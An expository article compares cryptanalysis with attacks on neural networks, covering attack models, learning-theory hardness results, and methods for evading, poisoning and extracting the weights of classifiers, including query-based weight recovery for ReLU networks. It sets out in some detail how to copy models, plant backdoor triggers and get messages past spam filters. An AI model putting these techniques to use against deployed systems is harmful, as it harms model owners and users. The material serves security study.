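# Cryptanalysis as a model for attacks on neural networks

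## Ciphers, neural networks and the attacks on each

Cryptanalysis is the study of how to defeat ciphers, either by reading messages meant for someone else or by finding the secret key that protects them. Security researchers have applied its vocabulary and some of its methods to neural networks, the trained mathematical functions behind image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. They use terms such as keys, oracles, chosen-plaintext attacks and breaks where a machine learning researcher might refer to weights, queries and errors. For some of them, the comparison goes beyond terminology. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, argued that stealing a network's weights is "a cryptanalytic problem in disguise". The comparison is much looser for other attacks on networks.

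### Ciphers

A cipher uses a secret value, the key, to turn a readable message, the plaintext, into a scrambled one, the ciphertext. *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976), which proposed public-key encryption, describes a cipher as a family of invertible functions from plaintexts to ciphertexts. The key $k$ selects one function from the family, written $E_k$, and the ciphertext of $x$ is $y = E_k(x)$. The Caesar cipher, a toy example, moves every letter $k$ places along the alphabet, so $E_3$ turns "cab" into "fde", and anyone who knows that $k$ is 3 can move the letters back.

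The Caesar cipher has only 26 keys, so an attacker can try them all. Having many keys does not guarantee security. A cipher that replaces each letter with another according to a secret table has about $4 \times 10^{26}$ keys, but an attacker can still break it by counting how often each symbol occurs. Diffie and Hellman wrote that a designer should make encryption and decryption inexpensive and any successful attack too expensive to be worthwhile. The one-time pad, whose random key is as long as the message, withstands even unlimited computation, but keys of that length are impractical for most uses. An ordinary cipher's ciphertext contains enough information to determine the key, so its security depends on how much computation is needed to find it.

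Block ciphers work on fixed-length blocks of bits. The standard example is AES, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose in 2000 after a public call for candidates. NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001) sets the block at 128 bits and allows keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. AES arranges the block as a four-by-four grid of bytes and transforms it in 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on the key length. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed table called the S-box, shifts the rows by different amounts, mixes the bytes within each column (the final round skips this step), and then combines the grid with a round key, a string of bits derived from the main key.

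None of these steps is hard to undo alone, and NIST publishes all of them. The secret enters only through the round keys. The S-box is the only non-linear step. Without it, for any given key, all the rounds would combine into a single affine transformation, which is multiplication by a matrix followed by the addition of a vector. An attacker could work out this transformation from a modest number of plaintexts and their ciphertexts by solving linear equations.

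### Attack models and breaks

Cryptographers classify attacks by the information and access the attacker has. They generally assume that the attacker knows the cipher's design, following Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public.

In a ciphertext-only attack, the attacker sees only outputs. The classic method is to count letters. About 13 percent of the letters in English text are *e*, so the most common symbol in a simple substitution cipher probably stands for *e*. In a known-plaintext attack, the attacker has matching inputs and outputs but did not choose them. Diffie and Hellman point out that this can happen when a company sends an encrypted press release and later publishes the text.

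In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker picks the inputs and sees their outputs. This requires an oracle, a system that answers queries without revealing its internal workings. Military aircraft have served as oracles. To tell friend from foe, a radar sends a challenge to an approaching plane, which encrypts it and sends back the result. While the plane is over enemy territory, enemy codebreakers can send it challenges and study the replies. The attack is adaptive if the attacker uses earlier replies to choose later challenges.

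In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker can also have ciphertexts of their choice decrypted, or at least learn something about the decryptions. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Cryptanalysis* gives the example of Bleichenbacher's 1998 attack on a version of RSA, a public-key cipher. The attacker sends crafted ciphertexts to a server, notes which ones it accepts, and gradually recovers an encrypted message.

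Diffie and Hellman advised designers to judge a cipher by the stronger attacks, even though chosen plaintexts are hard to obtain in practice. One of their reasons was convenience, since many ciphers that are hard to analyse from ciphertext alone fail at once under known or chosen plaintexts. They also described cryptanalysis as a form of what engineers call system identification, which means working out an unknown system from its inputs and outputs. Known plaintexts correspond to passive observation of the system and chosen plaintexts to active experiment. People in most of these fields, such as fault diagnosis, want a system that is easy to identify, whereas cryptographers want one that is hard to identify.

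Recovering the key is the most complete success an attacker can have, but a cipher can count as broken even if its key stays secret. Suppose an oracle contains either $E_k$, with a secret key, or a function chosen at random from all those with the same possible inputs and outputs. The cipher is broken if an attacker with feasible resources can tell which one the oracle contains noticeably more often than by guessing. (For a block cipher, the comparison is with a random permutation, since no two plaintexts share a ciphertext.) Cryptographers call a contest with exact rules of this kind a security game.

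An attacker can sometimes distinguish a cipher from a random function without learning anything about the key. Suppose the last bit of every ciphertext equals the last bit of its plaintext, whatever the key. A random function would match on twenty queries in a row about once in a million trials, so after twenty matches the attacker can be almost certain that the function is the cipher. The cipher is still defective, because it reveals one bit of every plaintext block.

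### Neural networks

A neural network is also a function with a parameter. In the notation $f_\theta$, the function takes an input $x$, such as an image, and returns an output, such as a score or a label, while $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers that fix its behaviour. People often call these numbers simply the weights. Carlini and colleagues define a network as a chain of linear layers that alternate with a simple non-linear function $\sigma$:

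$$f_\theta = f_{r+1} \circ \sigma \circ f_r \circ \cdots \circ \sigma \circ f_1, \qquad f_j(x) = A^{(j)}x + b^{(j)}.$$

The matrix $A^{(j)}$ holds the weights of layer $j$ in the narrow sense, and the vector $b^{(j)}$ holds its biases, the constants that the layer adds after the multiplication. In the networks that Carlini and colleagues study, $\sigma$ is the ReLU, the function $\max(x, 0)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. One row of the matrix, its bias and the ReLU that follows make up a neuron. A neuron with a single input, a weight of 2 and a bias of −6 returns 4 when the input is 5 and 0 when the input is 1. Its graph is flat up to 3 and then rises in a straight line. A network of such neurons is also piecewise linear, which means that its graph is straight except at the creases where some neuron switches on or off.

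Carlini and colleagues compare the layers of a network to the rounds of a block cipher. As an aid to understanding, one can also compare the ReLU to the S-box. Without the ReLU, two layers would compute $A^{(2)}(A^{(1)}x + b^{(1)}) + b^{(2)}$, which is again one matrix times $x$ plus one vector, so any number of layers could do no more than one. The comparison stops there, because the S-box is one-to-one and someone with the key can run it backwards, whereas the ReLU discards information by sending every negative number to zero.

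Training sets a network's weights. In supervised learning, a common form of training, the developer supplies examples with their correct labels, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from those labels. The algorithm usually computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how quickly the loss rises or falls as each weight changes, and repeatedly moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training is often expensive and is partly random. Carlini and colleagues note that training the same model several times produces different weights each time.

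Ideally, a cipher's owner simply draws the key at random, so it carries no information about anything else. A network's weights carry information about the examples used to train them, which is why some attackers want the data rather than the weights themselves. Weights also take up far more space than a key. A network with 784 inputs (the pixels of a small image), one layer of 128 neurons and one output has 100,480 weights, not counting biases. At 64 bits each, they fill more than 6.4 million bits, compared with 128 for the shortest AES key. This larger size is not evidence of security, since the substitution cipher also has an enormous number of keys and is easy to break.

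Attackers differ in how much of a network they can see. White-box access means access to its weights and architecture, while black-box access means access only to its outputs, typically through an online service that answers queries. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST report that sets out a common terminology for the field, also includes the training data in white-box knowledge and places gray-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. Black-box access also varies. One service may return a score for every class, say 0.93 for "cat" and 0.05 for "dog", while another returns only the predicted class, "cat". The second, more restricted kind is called hard-label access.

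### Attacks on models

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. For instance, researchers have made a classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. Vassilev and colleagues call such attacks evasion, and they report simpler versions outside the laboratory, where the makers of phishing pages crop, mask or blur images to get past a detector.

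Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour or recovering its weights through queries. Companies that sell access to a model have reason to fear it because good training data and repeated training runs cost money. An attacker may want a copy that does the same task about as well, or one that reproduces even the original's mistakes.

Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker adds or alters training examples, either to degrade the model overall or to plant a backdoor that makes it misclassify any input containing a certain trigger, such as a small patch on an image. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter in this way and get later malicious messages past it.

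In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. If the data came from patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals that they have the disease. A simple method is to measure the model's loss on the record. Training lowers the loss on the examples it uses, so an unusually low loss suggests that the record was among them.

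Other attackers try to recover private inputs, which may be training data or data that the owner encoded before sharing. Carlini and colleagues mention attacks that reconstruct identifiable faces from a face recognition model and extract sensitive text, such as credit card numbers, from a language model. Vassilev and colleagues observe that model inversion, the technique used to reconstruct the faces, produces images similar to those in the training set but cannot directly recover the originals.

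### Two readings of the comparison

One way to compare attacks on neural networks with cryptanalysis is to treat the weights as the key the attacker wants. Carlini and colleagues compare a cipher $E_k$ with a network $f_\theta$ and conclude that learning $\theta$ from an oracle resembles a chosen-plaintext attack on an unconventional cipher. Decades earlier, the cryptographer Ronald Rivest had matched cryptanalytic attack models with types of queries in machine learning. Carlini and colleagues reason that cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand chosen-plaintext attacks, while developers design networks for accuracy without considering such attacks, so it would be very surprising if networks resisted them. This is a good reason to expect weakness, but only experiments and proofs can show how many queries an attack needs or whether it works on a network of a given size.

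Carlini and colleagues also list places where the analogy fits poorly. Distinguishing a cipher from a random function counts as a break, but for model extraction they are interested only in attacks that reveal actual weights. A network that recognises handwritten digits is plainly not a random function, so showing this has little value. A network usually turns a large input into a small output, so it is more like a message authentication code (a keyed function that computes a short tag to show that a message is genuine) than a cipher. But a second message with the same tag would be a serious flaw in the code, whereas a classifier should give the same label to many pictures of cats. They consider arithmetic the most important difference in practice. Ciphers compute exactly, in finite number systems, while networks compute with rounded real numbers, so an attacker on a network has to cope with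 rounding errors.

On the other reading the attacker wants a wrong output and may already hold the weights. The white-box attacks that Vassilev and colleagues describe are of this sort. Given an input $x$ and a wrong class $t$, the attacker looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that makes the network answer $t$:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_\theta(x + \delta) = t,$$

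where $f_\theta$ now stands for the predicted class. The calculation relies on gradients, as training does, except that the weights stay fixed and the input moves. Cryptanalysis offers no close counterpart to this situation, because someone who holds a cipher's key can already read the messages. Any likeness has to lie in the method, in following a small change of input through one layer after another much as a codebreaker follows differences through the rounds of a cipher.

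Data poisoning, membership inference and the recovery of private inputs fit neither reading well. A poisoner interferes with the training that produces the weights, and someone who tests for membership wants to learn about the training data. Researchers on membership inference have borrowed mainly the formal apparatus of cryptography, defining an attacker's success by a game between the attacker and a challenger.

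The same attacker may pursue both aims in turn. Vassilev and colleagues note that model extraction is often a step towards something else, and Carlini and colleagues say that companies keep weights secret partly because white-box evasion is easy. For example, someone who has recovered a spam filter's weights through queries can work out on their own computer which messages it will let through, without querying the service again.

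## How the attack models of cryptography match the ways of querying a model

In *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (1991), Rivest called cryptanalysis and machine learning "sister fields". A codebreaker who lacks only the key must work out which decryption function the users chose, often using matching plaintexts and ciphertexts. A learning algorithm solves the same kind of problem when it identifies an unknown function from examples of its inputs and outputs.

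Rivest matched terms from cryptanalysis with terms from machine learning. A secret key corresponds to a target function, which the learner wants to identify, and the key space corresponds to the class of functions that the target might be. Attack models correspond to learning protocols, the rules for how a learner gets its information. The unicity distance of a cipher, which measures how much ciphertext is needed to determine the key, corresponds to sample complexity, the number of examples a learner needs.

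### Examples and queries

A known-plaintext attack corresponds to learning from random examples. The standard theoretical model of such learning is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. The learner receives random inputs from some distribution, each with its correct output. With high probability, it must produce a function that is wrong on only a small fraction of further inputs from the same distribution. Like an attacker who has an encrypted press release and its published text, the learner doesn't choose which pairs it gets.

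Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied learners that can ask questions about an unknown set. In a membership query, the learner picks an item and asks whether it belongs to the set. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole set and, if the proposal is wrong, receives a counterexample, which is an item that belongs to only one of the two sets. In her example, the unknown set contains every pair of poker hands in which the first hand beats the second. The learner makes a membership query by naming two hands. In an equivalence query, it might propose that the first hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value, and the counterexample could be a pair of twos that loses to a pair of jacks. Angluin defined four other queries, in which the learner asks whether a proposed set lies inside the unknown set, contains it, is disjoint from it, or covers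 everything outside it.

A membership query is an oracle query to a function with two possible outputs. Equivalence queries are harder to match, since no owner of a cipher would correct an attacker's guess at the key. But Angluin showed that a learner can replace them with random examples if it accepts a small error. A proposal that is wrong on more than 1 percent of inputs has less than a 1 percent chance of agreeing with 500 random examples. A codebreaker runs much the same test when trying a candidate key on known pairs of plaintext and ciphertext.

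Rivest pairs membership queries with chosen-ciphertext attacks because his unknown function is the decryption function, which takes ciphertexts as input. His main example is a cipher in which the sender combines each message bit with $f(c)$, where $c$ is the last $n$ bits of ciphertext and $f$ is a secret function that serves as the key. An attacker with matching plaintext and ciphertext can work out a list of inputs and outputs of $f$, while one who can choose the ciphertext can query $f$ on any input. Carlini and colleagues instead compare a network to the encryption function, so a query corresponds to a chosen plaintext.

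The type of access can matter a great deal in both fields. Rivest's example from cryptography is Michael Rabin's signature scheme. Forging a signature from the public key alone is provably as hard as factoring a large number, but an attacker who can get signatures on specially constructed messages can factor the signer's number and break the scheme completely. A similar gap exists for finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and then accept or reject it. Angluin found an efficient way to identify them exactly with membership and equivalence queries, but learning them from random examples alone is as hard as breaking well-known ciphers.

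### How much data determines the function

Claude Shannon defined the unicity distance as

$$\frac{H(K)}{D},$$

where $H(K)$ is the average number of bits it takes to describe a key and $D$ is the redundancy of the language. Redundancy measures how predictable the language is. A random letter carries 4.7 bits of information, and Rivest puts the redundancy of English at about 2.3 bits per letter, which leaves about 2.4 bits of real content.

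The substitution cipher from the previous section has about $4 \times 10^{26}$ keys, or 88 bits. Decrypting a message with a wrong key produces something close to random letters, and roughly one in $2^{2.3n}$ random strings of $n$ letters is acceptable English. The expected number of wrong keys that still give a plausible message is therefore about

$$2^{88 - 2.3n}.$$

With 20 letters of ciphertext, about four trillion wrong keys remain. The number falls to one at $n = 88/2.3$, or about 38 letters, and to less than one hundred-millionth at 50 letters. These are only estimates. A message of 38 letters will probably lack several letters of the alphabet, so the codebreaker may be able to read it without knowing the whole table.

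A ciphertext-only attacker needs those 38 letters. A chosen-plaintext attacker can ask for the encryption of the letters *a* to *y*, which gives 25 entries of the table, and fill in the last one by elimination.

A linear function with 784 inputs, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, has 784 weights and a bias, so 785 unknown numbers. Each query gives one linear equation in them, and 785 independent queries determine them all, provided the outputs are exact. With one query fewer, infinitely many functions would still fit. The easiest method is to query the all-zero input, which returns $b$, and then to set one input at a time to 1 and subtract $b$ from the result to get that input's weight.

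An attacker who only observes can use the same equations, but only if the observed inputs are independent. Suppose the inputs are pictures in which one corner pixel is always black (value 0). The weight on that pixel never affects an output, so the attacker can't learn it from any number of these pictures. An attacker who chooses the inputs can make the pixel white and recover the weight.

The two counts have different units, because the unicity distance counts bits of a finite key and the linear example counts real numbers. Rivest notes that a learner may face infinitely many possible targets but needs only an approximately correct answer, and that theorists handle this with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of points that functions in a class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with 784 inputs and a bias, this dimension is also 785.

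Having enough data to determine a function does not make the function easy to find. Two known pairs of plaintext and ciphertext blocks almost certainly determine a 128-bit AES key, but nobody has a practical way to compute the key from them. By contrast, a computer can solve 785 linear equations in a fraction of a second.

### Where the two fields differ

A codebreaker usually wants the exact key. Rivest explains that the functions used in ciphers normally have no good approximations, so an almost correct answer is of little use. Learning theorists often accept an approximate answer when the learner has only random examples, and expect an exact one when it can make queries.

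One goal can be much harder to reach than the other. Angluin considers an unknown set that contains just one string of $n$ bits. A learner with membership and equivalence queries needs $2^n - 1$ queries in the worst case to identify the string, as in a brute-force search for a key. A PAC learner needs only a reasonably large sample of examples. If the string appears in the sample, the learner has identified it. If not, the string must be rare, so the learner can guess any string it has not seen and will seldom be wrong about new examples.

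An approximation is sometimes enough to break a cipher too. In Rivest's example with the secret function $f$, an attacker who learns to predict $f$ correctly 99 percent of the time can decrypt 99 percent of the message bits. He suggested that designers of such ciphers avoid functions that learning algorithms can infer, though he called these attacks speculative and left the testing to others.

Cryptographers usually assume the attacker knows the length of the key, but many learning theorists assume the size of the target function is unknown, as when someone fits a curve to noisy points without knowing the degree of the polynomial. The learner then has to trade a simpler function against a closer fit. An attacker who does not know how many layers and neurons a network has is in a similar position.

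Learning theorists have also studied noise more carefully than cryptographers have. Rivest thought this was because even a little noise can make both cryptanalysis and legitimate decryption hopeless, although some ciphers use noise deliberately to improve security. A codebreaker can also exploit knowledge of the messages' language, whereas a PAC learner has to succeed whatever distribution its examples come from.

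### Turning ciphers into hard learning problems

A cipher is an example of a hard learning problem if nobody can efficiently learn its decryption function. Valiant pointed this out in 1984, using the work of Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali on pseudorandom functions. These are keyed functions that no efficient algorithm can tell from random ones, even if it chooses its own queries. They exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. A learner that could predict a pseudorandom function on new inputs could also distinguish it from a random function, since nobody can predict a random one. So if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn every function that a small circuit can compute.

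Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, looked for much simpler functions that are still hard to learn. They treated an eavesdropper, Eve, as a learning algorithm. In a public-key system, anyone can encrypt, so Eve can pick messages, encrypt them and collect as many examples of the decryption function as she likes. If she could learn the function from these examples, she could read other people's messages.

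One of their constructions uses RSA. The public key is an exponent $e$ and a number $N$ that is the product of two secret primes. A message $x$ is encrypted as $r = x^e \bmod N$, the remainder when $x^e$ is divided by $N$, and the key's owner recovers $x$ by computing $r^d \bmod N$ with a secret exponent $d$. In a toy version with $N = 33$, $e = 3$ and $d = 7$, the message 5 becomes 26. The learner is given 26 and has to predict whether the message was odd or even. Any efficient algorithm that did this even slightly better than chance for large $N$ would break RSA, because earlier researchers had shown how to turn a small advantage in guessing a message's parity into a method for recovering the whole message.

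Raising a number to a large power takes many steps, so this decryption function is not yet simple. Kearns and Valiant therefore include the successive squares $r, r^2, r^4, \ldots$ (all modulo $N$) in each example. Eve can compute these from $r$, so they reveal nothing new to her. The owner only has to multiply together the squares whose exponents add up to the secret exponent. In the toy version the squares are 26, 16 and 25, and since $7 = 1 + 2 + 4$, the owner computes $26 \times 16 \times 25 \bmod 33 = 5$.

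Very simple machinery can do this multiplication. If RSA is secure, no efficient algorithm can learn all Boolean formulas of moderate size, all finite automata, or all threshold circuits of a certain fixed depth. Each gate in a threshold circuit outputs 1 when at least a set number of its inputs are 1. Kearns and Valiant describe these circuits as a simplified form of neural network. They also proved the same results from the assumed difficulty of two other number theory problems, including factoring.

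Eve's examples are random, which leaves open whether queries would help. In 1991 Angluin and Kharitonov answered this for several classes of functions in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* They used a public-key system that Moni Naor and Moti Yung had proved secure against chosen-ciphertext attacks. The learner's target is the set of ciphertexts that decrypt to 1, so a membership query is a request for a decryption. The learner can make random examples by encrypting random bits, and the new example it has to classify is the ciphertext the attacker wants to read. An efficient learner would therefore be a successful chosen-ciphertext attacker. Under the assumptions Kearns and Valiant used, Boolean formulas and threshold circuits of fixed depth stay hard to learn even with queries, but Angluin's algorithm can learn single finite automata.

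Angluin and Kharitonov also used digital signatures to make queries useless, by altering the target function to return 0 unless the input carries a valid signature. The learner cannot forge signatures, so it gets informative answers only about examples it already has. From this they concluded that queries probably do not help with learning certain standard types of logical formula. Either an efficient learner can learn these formulas without queries, at least when the examples come from distributions that are not too complex, or no efficient learner can learn them even with queries.

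These theorems offer little protection to a trained network. They concern the hardest functions in each class, on inputs that are encrypted messages, and nothing in ordinary training favors such functions. Threshold circuits also return a single bit, while many online models return detailed scores. The theorems therefore do not contradict the recovery of weights from ReLU networks through queries.

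### Threat models in machine learning security

Spam gave researchers a practical reason to study attackers who query a model. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) considered a spammer who can send messages to a test account and see which ones the filter blocks. The spammer does not need to know the filter completely, only to find a message that gets through and differs as little as possible from the one they want to send.

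For a linear classifier with continuous inputs, the attacker starts with one blocked input and one accepted input, and changes the first into the second one feature at a time. The feature whose change flips the label has a non-zero weight. The attacker then finds a point very close to the boundary, moves a set distance away from it, and measures how far each of the other features has to change to flip the label. Features with larger weights need smaller changes. This yields all the weights, as accurately as the attacker likes, up to a common scale, which cannot be determined from the labels. Each measurement takes several queries. At 20 queries per weight, a classifier with 784 inputs would need about 15,700, compared with 785 if the model returned exact scores.

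Features that can only be on or off, such as the presence of a word, make the task harder. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works. They also gave an efficient attack that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. In tests on filters trained with 500,000 Hotmail messages, over half of the successful attacks came within 17 percent of the minimum, and none exceeded it by more than 50 percent. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the attacker's word list. In 16 percent of runs against one filter and 28 percent against the other, the attacker failed at the first step, finding a feature that flipped the label.

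The NP-completeness result gives the filter's owner little security, because it applies only to the worst cases, whereas a cipher has to be hard to break for almost every key. An attacker who only wants to get a message through can also succeed without solving the hard problem.

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues proposed a more general classification, with intrusion detection as their main example. They call an attack causative if it alters the training process and exploratory if it only probes or analyses the trained system. An attack may target particular inputs or be indiscriminate. It may violate integrity, by letting an intrusion pass as normal, or availability, by causing so many errors that the system becomes unusable.

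Some of their assumptions would be familiar to a cryptographer. They treat the learning algorithm as public and call this standard security practice, which cryptographers know as Kerckhoffs's principle. They also suggest distinguishing between what an attacker learns from ordinary data and what the attacker learns from chosen points, much as cryptographers separate known from chosen plaintexts. But neither Lowd and Meek, who list seven references, nor Barreno and colleagues cite any work on cryptography. The closest is a study of attacks on digital watermarks, which Barreno and colleagues cite. Both groups cite Angluin and Valiant, so any influence from cryptography probably reached them through learning theory.

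### Matching access to attack models

The table below extends Rivest's correspondence to the kinds of access attackers have to neural networks, with the network as the counterpart of the encryption function. No work discussed above sets out the correspondence in this form. "None" marks an empty cell.

| Access to the model | Nearest attack on a cipher | Closeness of the match |
|---|---|---|
| White-box: weights and design | None | The attacker already holds the counterpart of the key |
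| Scores for chosen inputs | Chosen-plaintext | Close, apart from rounding |
| Hard labels for chosen inputs | Chosen-plaintext | Looser: each reply reveals only a class |
| Passive: inputs with their outputs | Known-plaintext | Close |
| Passive: outputs alone | Ciphertext-only | Loose: a label does not determine its input |
| None | Chosen-ciphertext | No service runs the network backwards |

The match in the hard-label row is loose because a cipher's oracle returns the whole ciphertext, while a hard-label model returns only the class. The attacker therefore has to look for inputs at which the class changes, as in the attack on linear classifiers. Passive access has received less attention than queries. Lowd and Meek left open what an attacker could learn from observation alone when test queries cost too much.

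Chosen-ciphertext attacks have no clear counterpart when the network takes the place of encryption, because a cipher can run in both directions and a classifier cannot. The holder of a key can decrypt any valid ciphertext to a single plaintext, but many different pictures produce the label "cat", and no online service offers to recover a particular picture from its label. These attacks do have a counterpart in the work of Rivest and of Angluin and Kharitonov, where the function to be learned is decryption.

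### Where poisoning fits

Data poisoning falls outside all four attack models. They describe what an attacker can observe or request once the key is fixed, whereas a poisoner helps to determine the weights. Tampering with key generation is a closer analogy, though it is meant only as an explanation. For instance, an attacker might alter the random number generator that produces a cipher's keys so that it picks from a short list. But that attacker wants to know the key, and the cipher still encrypts and decrypts correctly. A poisoner wants to change the model's behavior and may never learn the weights.

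Barreno and colleagues worked out the cost of one such attack. Their detector draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its training data and flags anything outside as abnormal. It regularly retrains on the points it has accepted. An attacker who wants it to accept a particular abnormal point can keep submitting points at the edge of the sphere, on the side nearest the target, so that the average creeps in that direction. If the detector starts with $N$ legitimate points and the attacker wants to move the centre by $D_R$ times the radius, the attack needs at least

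$$N\left(e^{D_R} - 1\right)$$

points. Moving a detector with 1,000 legitimate points by three radii would take at least 19,000. This calculation assumes that the attacker knows everything about the detector and supplies all the new data, so a real attacker would usually need more.

Ciphers have little that resembles this gradual movement. Rivest remarked that learning theorists study targets that drift, while users of a cipher change their keys abruptly.

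Like cryptographers, researchers on poisoning tend to assume a strong attacker. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, which concerns a widely used type of classifier, assumes that the attacker knows both the learning algorithm and the training data. The paper calls knowledge of the training data generally unrealistic, but assumes it in order to measure the worst case. It also notes that a real attacker could use a substitute set from the same distribution.

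## Recovering a network's weights with chosen inputs

An attacker can recover the weights of a linear function by querying it and solving linear equations. The graph of a ReLU network instead consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, and the crease a neuron makes reveals that neuron's weights. At the CRYPTO 2020 conference, Carlini and colleagues presented an attack that uses these creases to recover a whole network, one layer at a time. It built on earlier attacks that either produced approximate copies or worked only on shallow networks.

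### Solving equations and training copies

Commercial prediction services in 2016 often returned precise probabilities along with each label. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that simple models could be copied almost perfectly from these probabilities. A logistic regression, for example, gives an input $x$ with $d$ features a probability $p$ of belonging to a class, where

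$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta.$$

The attacker knows $x$ and $p$, so each answer gives one linear equation in the $d$ weights and the constant $\beta$, and $d+1$ independent queries determine them all. In their tests, the researchers needed 41 queries on average and at most 113. They also copied a digit classifier they had trained in their own Amazon account, with 650 queries in 70 seconds.

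The equations are harder to solve for a network with a hidden layer, a layer of neurons between the inputs and the output layer. Tramèr and colleagues therefore trained a copy on the answers to random queries. The original network had 20 hidden neurons and 2,225 unknown numbers. With 11,125 queries, the copy agreed with the original on 99.96 percent of test examples. Training can settle on different weights that also fit the answers well, so this method is not guaranteed to find the original weights.

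An attacker may need only an approximate copy of the network. An earlier attack would have needed about 800,000 queries to reconstruct the faces of 40 people from a face recognition model. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to train a copy, then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy without querying the original again.

### What counts as a copy

In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues distinguished accuracy from fidelity. An accurate copy does the task well, even if it corrects some of the original's mistakes. A faithful copy gives the same answers as the original, including the mistakes. An attacker who uses the copy to find adversarial examples for the original needs fidelity, because inputs that fool a faithful copy are more likely to fool the original too.

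Training a copy is a poor way to get very high fidelity, because training is partly random. In one experiment, even an attacker with the original network's exact training data could get a copy to agree with it on at most about 93.4 percent of test examples.

Two models that give the same output on every input are functionally equivalent. An attacker with query access can at best recover a functionally equivalent model, since many different sets of weights compute the same function. Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the function, as long as the next layer's weights follow the same order. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change it either, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(2z) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$.

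Carlini and colleagues allow for small errors. They call two models $f$ and $g$ $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs $S$ if

$$\Pr_{x \in S}\big[\,|f(x) - g(x)| \le \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 10^{-9}$, the outputs may differ by more than 0.001 on at most one input in a billion. Setting $\delta = 0$ allows no such inputs. Weights with small errors usually still give nearly correct outputs, unlike a cryptographic key, which is normally useless if it is slightly wrong.

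No attack can achieve functional equivalence efficiently on every network. Jagielski and colleagues describe two-layer networks of width $3k$ that return zero on all but a tiny fraction of inputs. If each input can take $p$ values, finding that fraction can require about $p^k$ queries. For images with 256 values per pixel and a network of width 30, that is about $256^{10}$, or $2^{80}$, queries. Angluin's example of a set containing a single unknown string is hard to learn for much the same reason. Anyone designing an efficient attack has to assume that the network has no such hard-to-find inputs. Jagielski and colleagues also proved that checking whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, even given the weights of both.

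### Following the creases

Mathematicians studied how to recover a network's weights long before there were online services to attack. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem back to the early 1990s. Charles Fefferman proved in 1994 that the outputs of a network with smooth S-shaped activation functions determine its architecture and weights, apart from trivial changes. His theorem assumes perfect knowledge of the outputs. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest had shown that even deciding whether some network with two layers and three neurons fits a given list of inputs and outputs is NP-complete. Canales-Martínez and colleagues point out that an attacker who can choose the inputs is unlikely to face this difficulty.

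Jagielski and colleagues used chosen inputs to recover the weights of networks with one hidden layer. They searched for critical points, the inputs at which one neuron's value before the ReLU is zero. The neuron switches on or off there, so the slope of the output changes, and the size of the change depends on the neuron's weights. They tested the attack on networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. Copies of networks with up to 50,000 parameters gave the same label as the original on all 10,000 test images. The copy of a network with 100,000 parameters disagreed with the original on about two of the images.

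They listed three obstacles to attacking deeper networks. The attacker cannot easily tell which layer a critical point belongs to. Neurons in later layers receive the outputs of earlier neurons, so the attacker controls their inputs only indirectly. Small numerical errors in the first recovered layer cause larger errors in the next.

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, used geometry to analyze deeper networks. The critical points of a first-layer neuron form a hyperplane, which is a line if the network has two inputs and a plane if it has three. The critical points of a later neuron form a surface that bends where it crosses the surface of a neuron in an earlier layer, and the amount of bending reveals the weight between neurons in adjacent layers. Rolnick and Körding proved that, under certain conditions, these surfaces determine the whole architecture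 and the hidden layers' weights, up to reordering and scaling. One condition is that the surfaces of connected neurons cross.

Their attacker does not need to know the architecture in advance. In experiments, though, they recovered only the first layer of networks with two, three or four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

### Extraction as cryptanalysis

Carlini and colleagues devised a chosen-plaintext attack in which the attacker runs the network on pairs of slightly different inputs and works out the weights from the differences between the outputs. They took this idea from differential cryptanalysis, which finds a cipher's key from how chosen differences between inputs affect the outputs. The attacker recovers the network one layer at a time, and each layer corresponds to a round of a cipher. Carlini and colleagues also measure an attack as cryptanalysts do, by how many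 chosen inputs and how much computation it requires.

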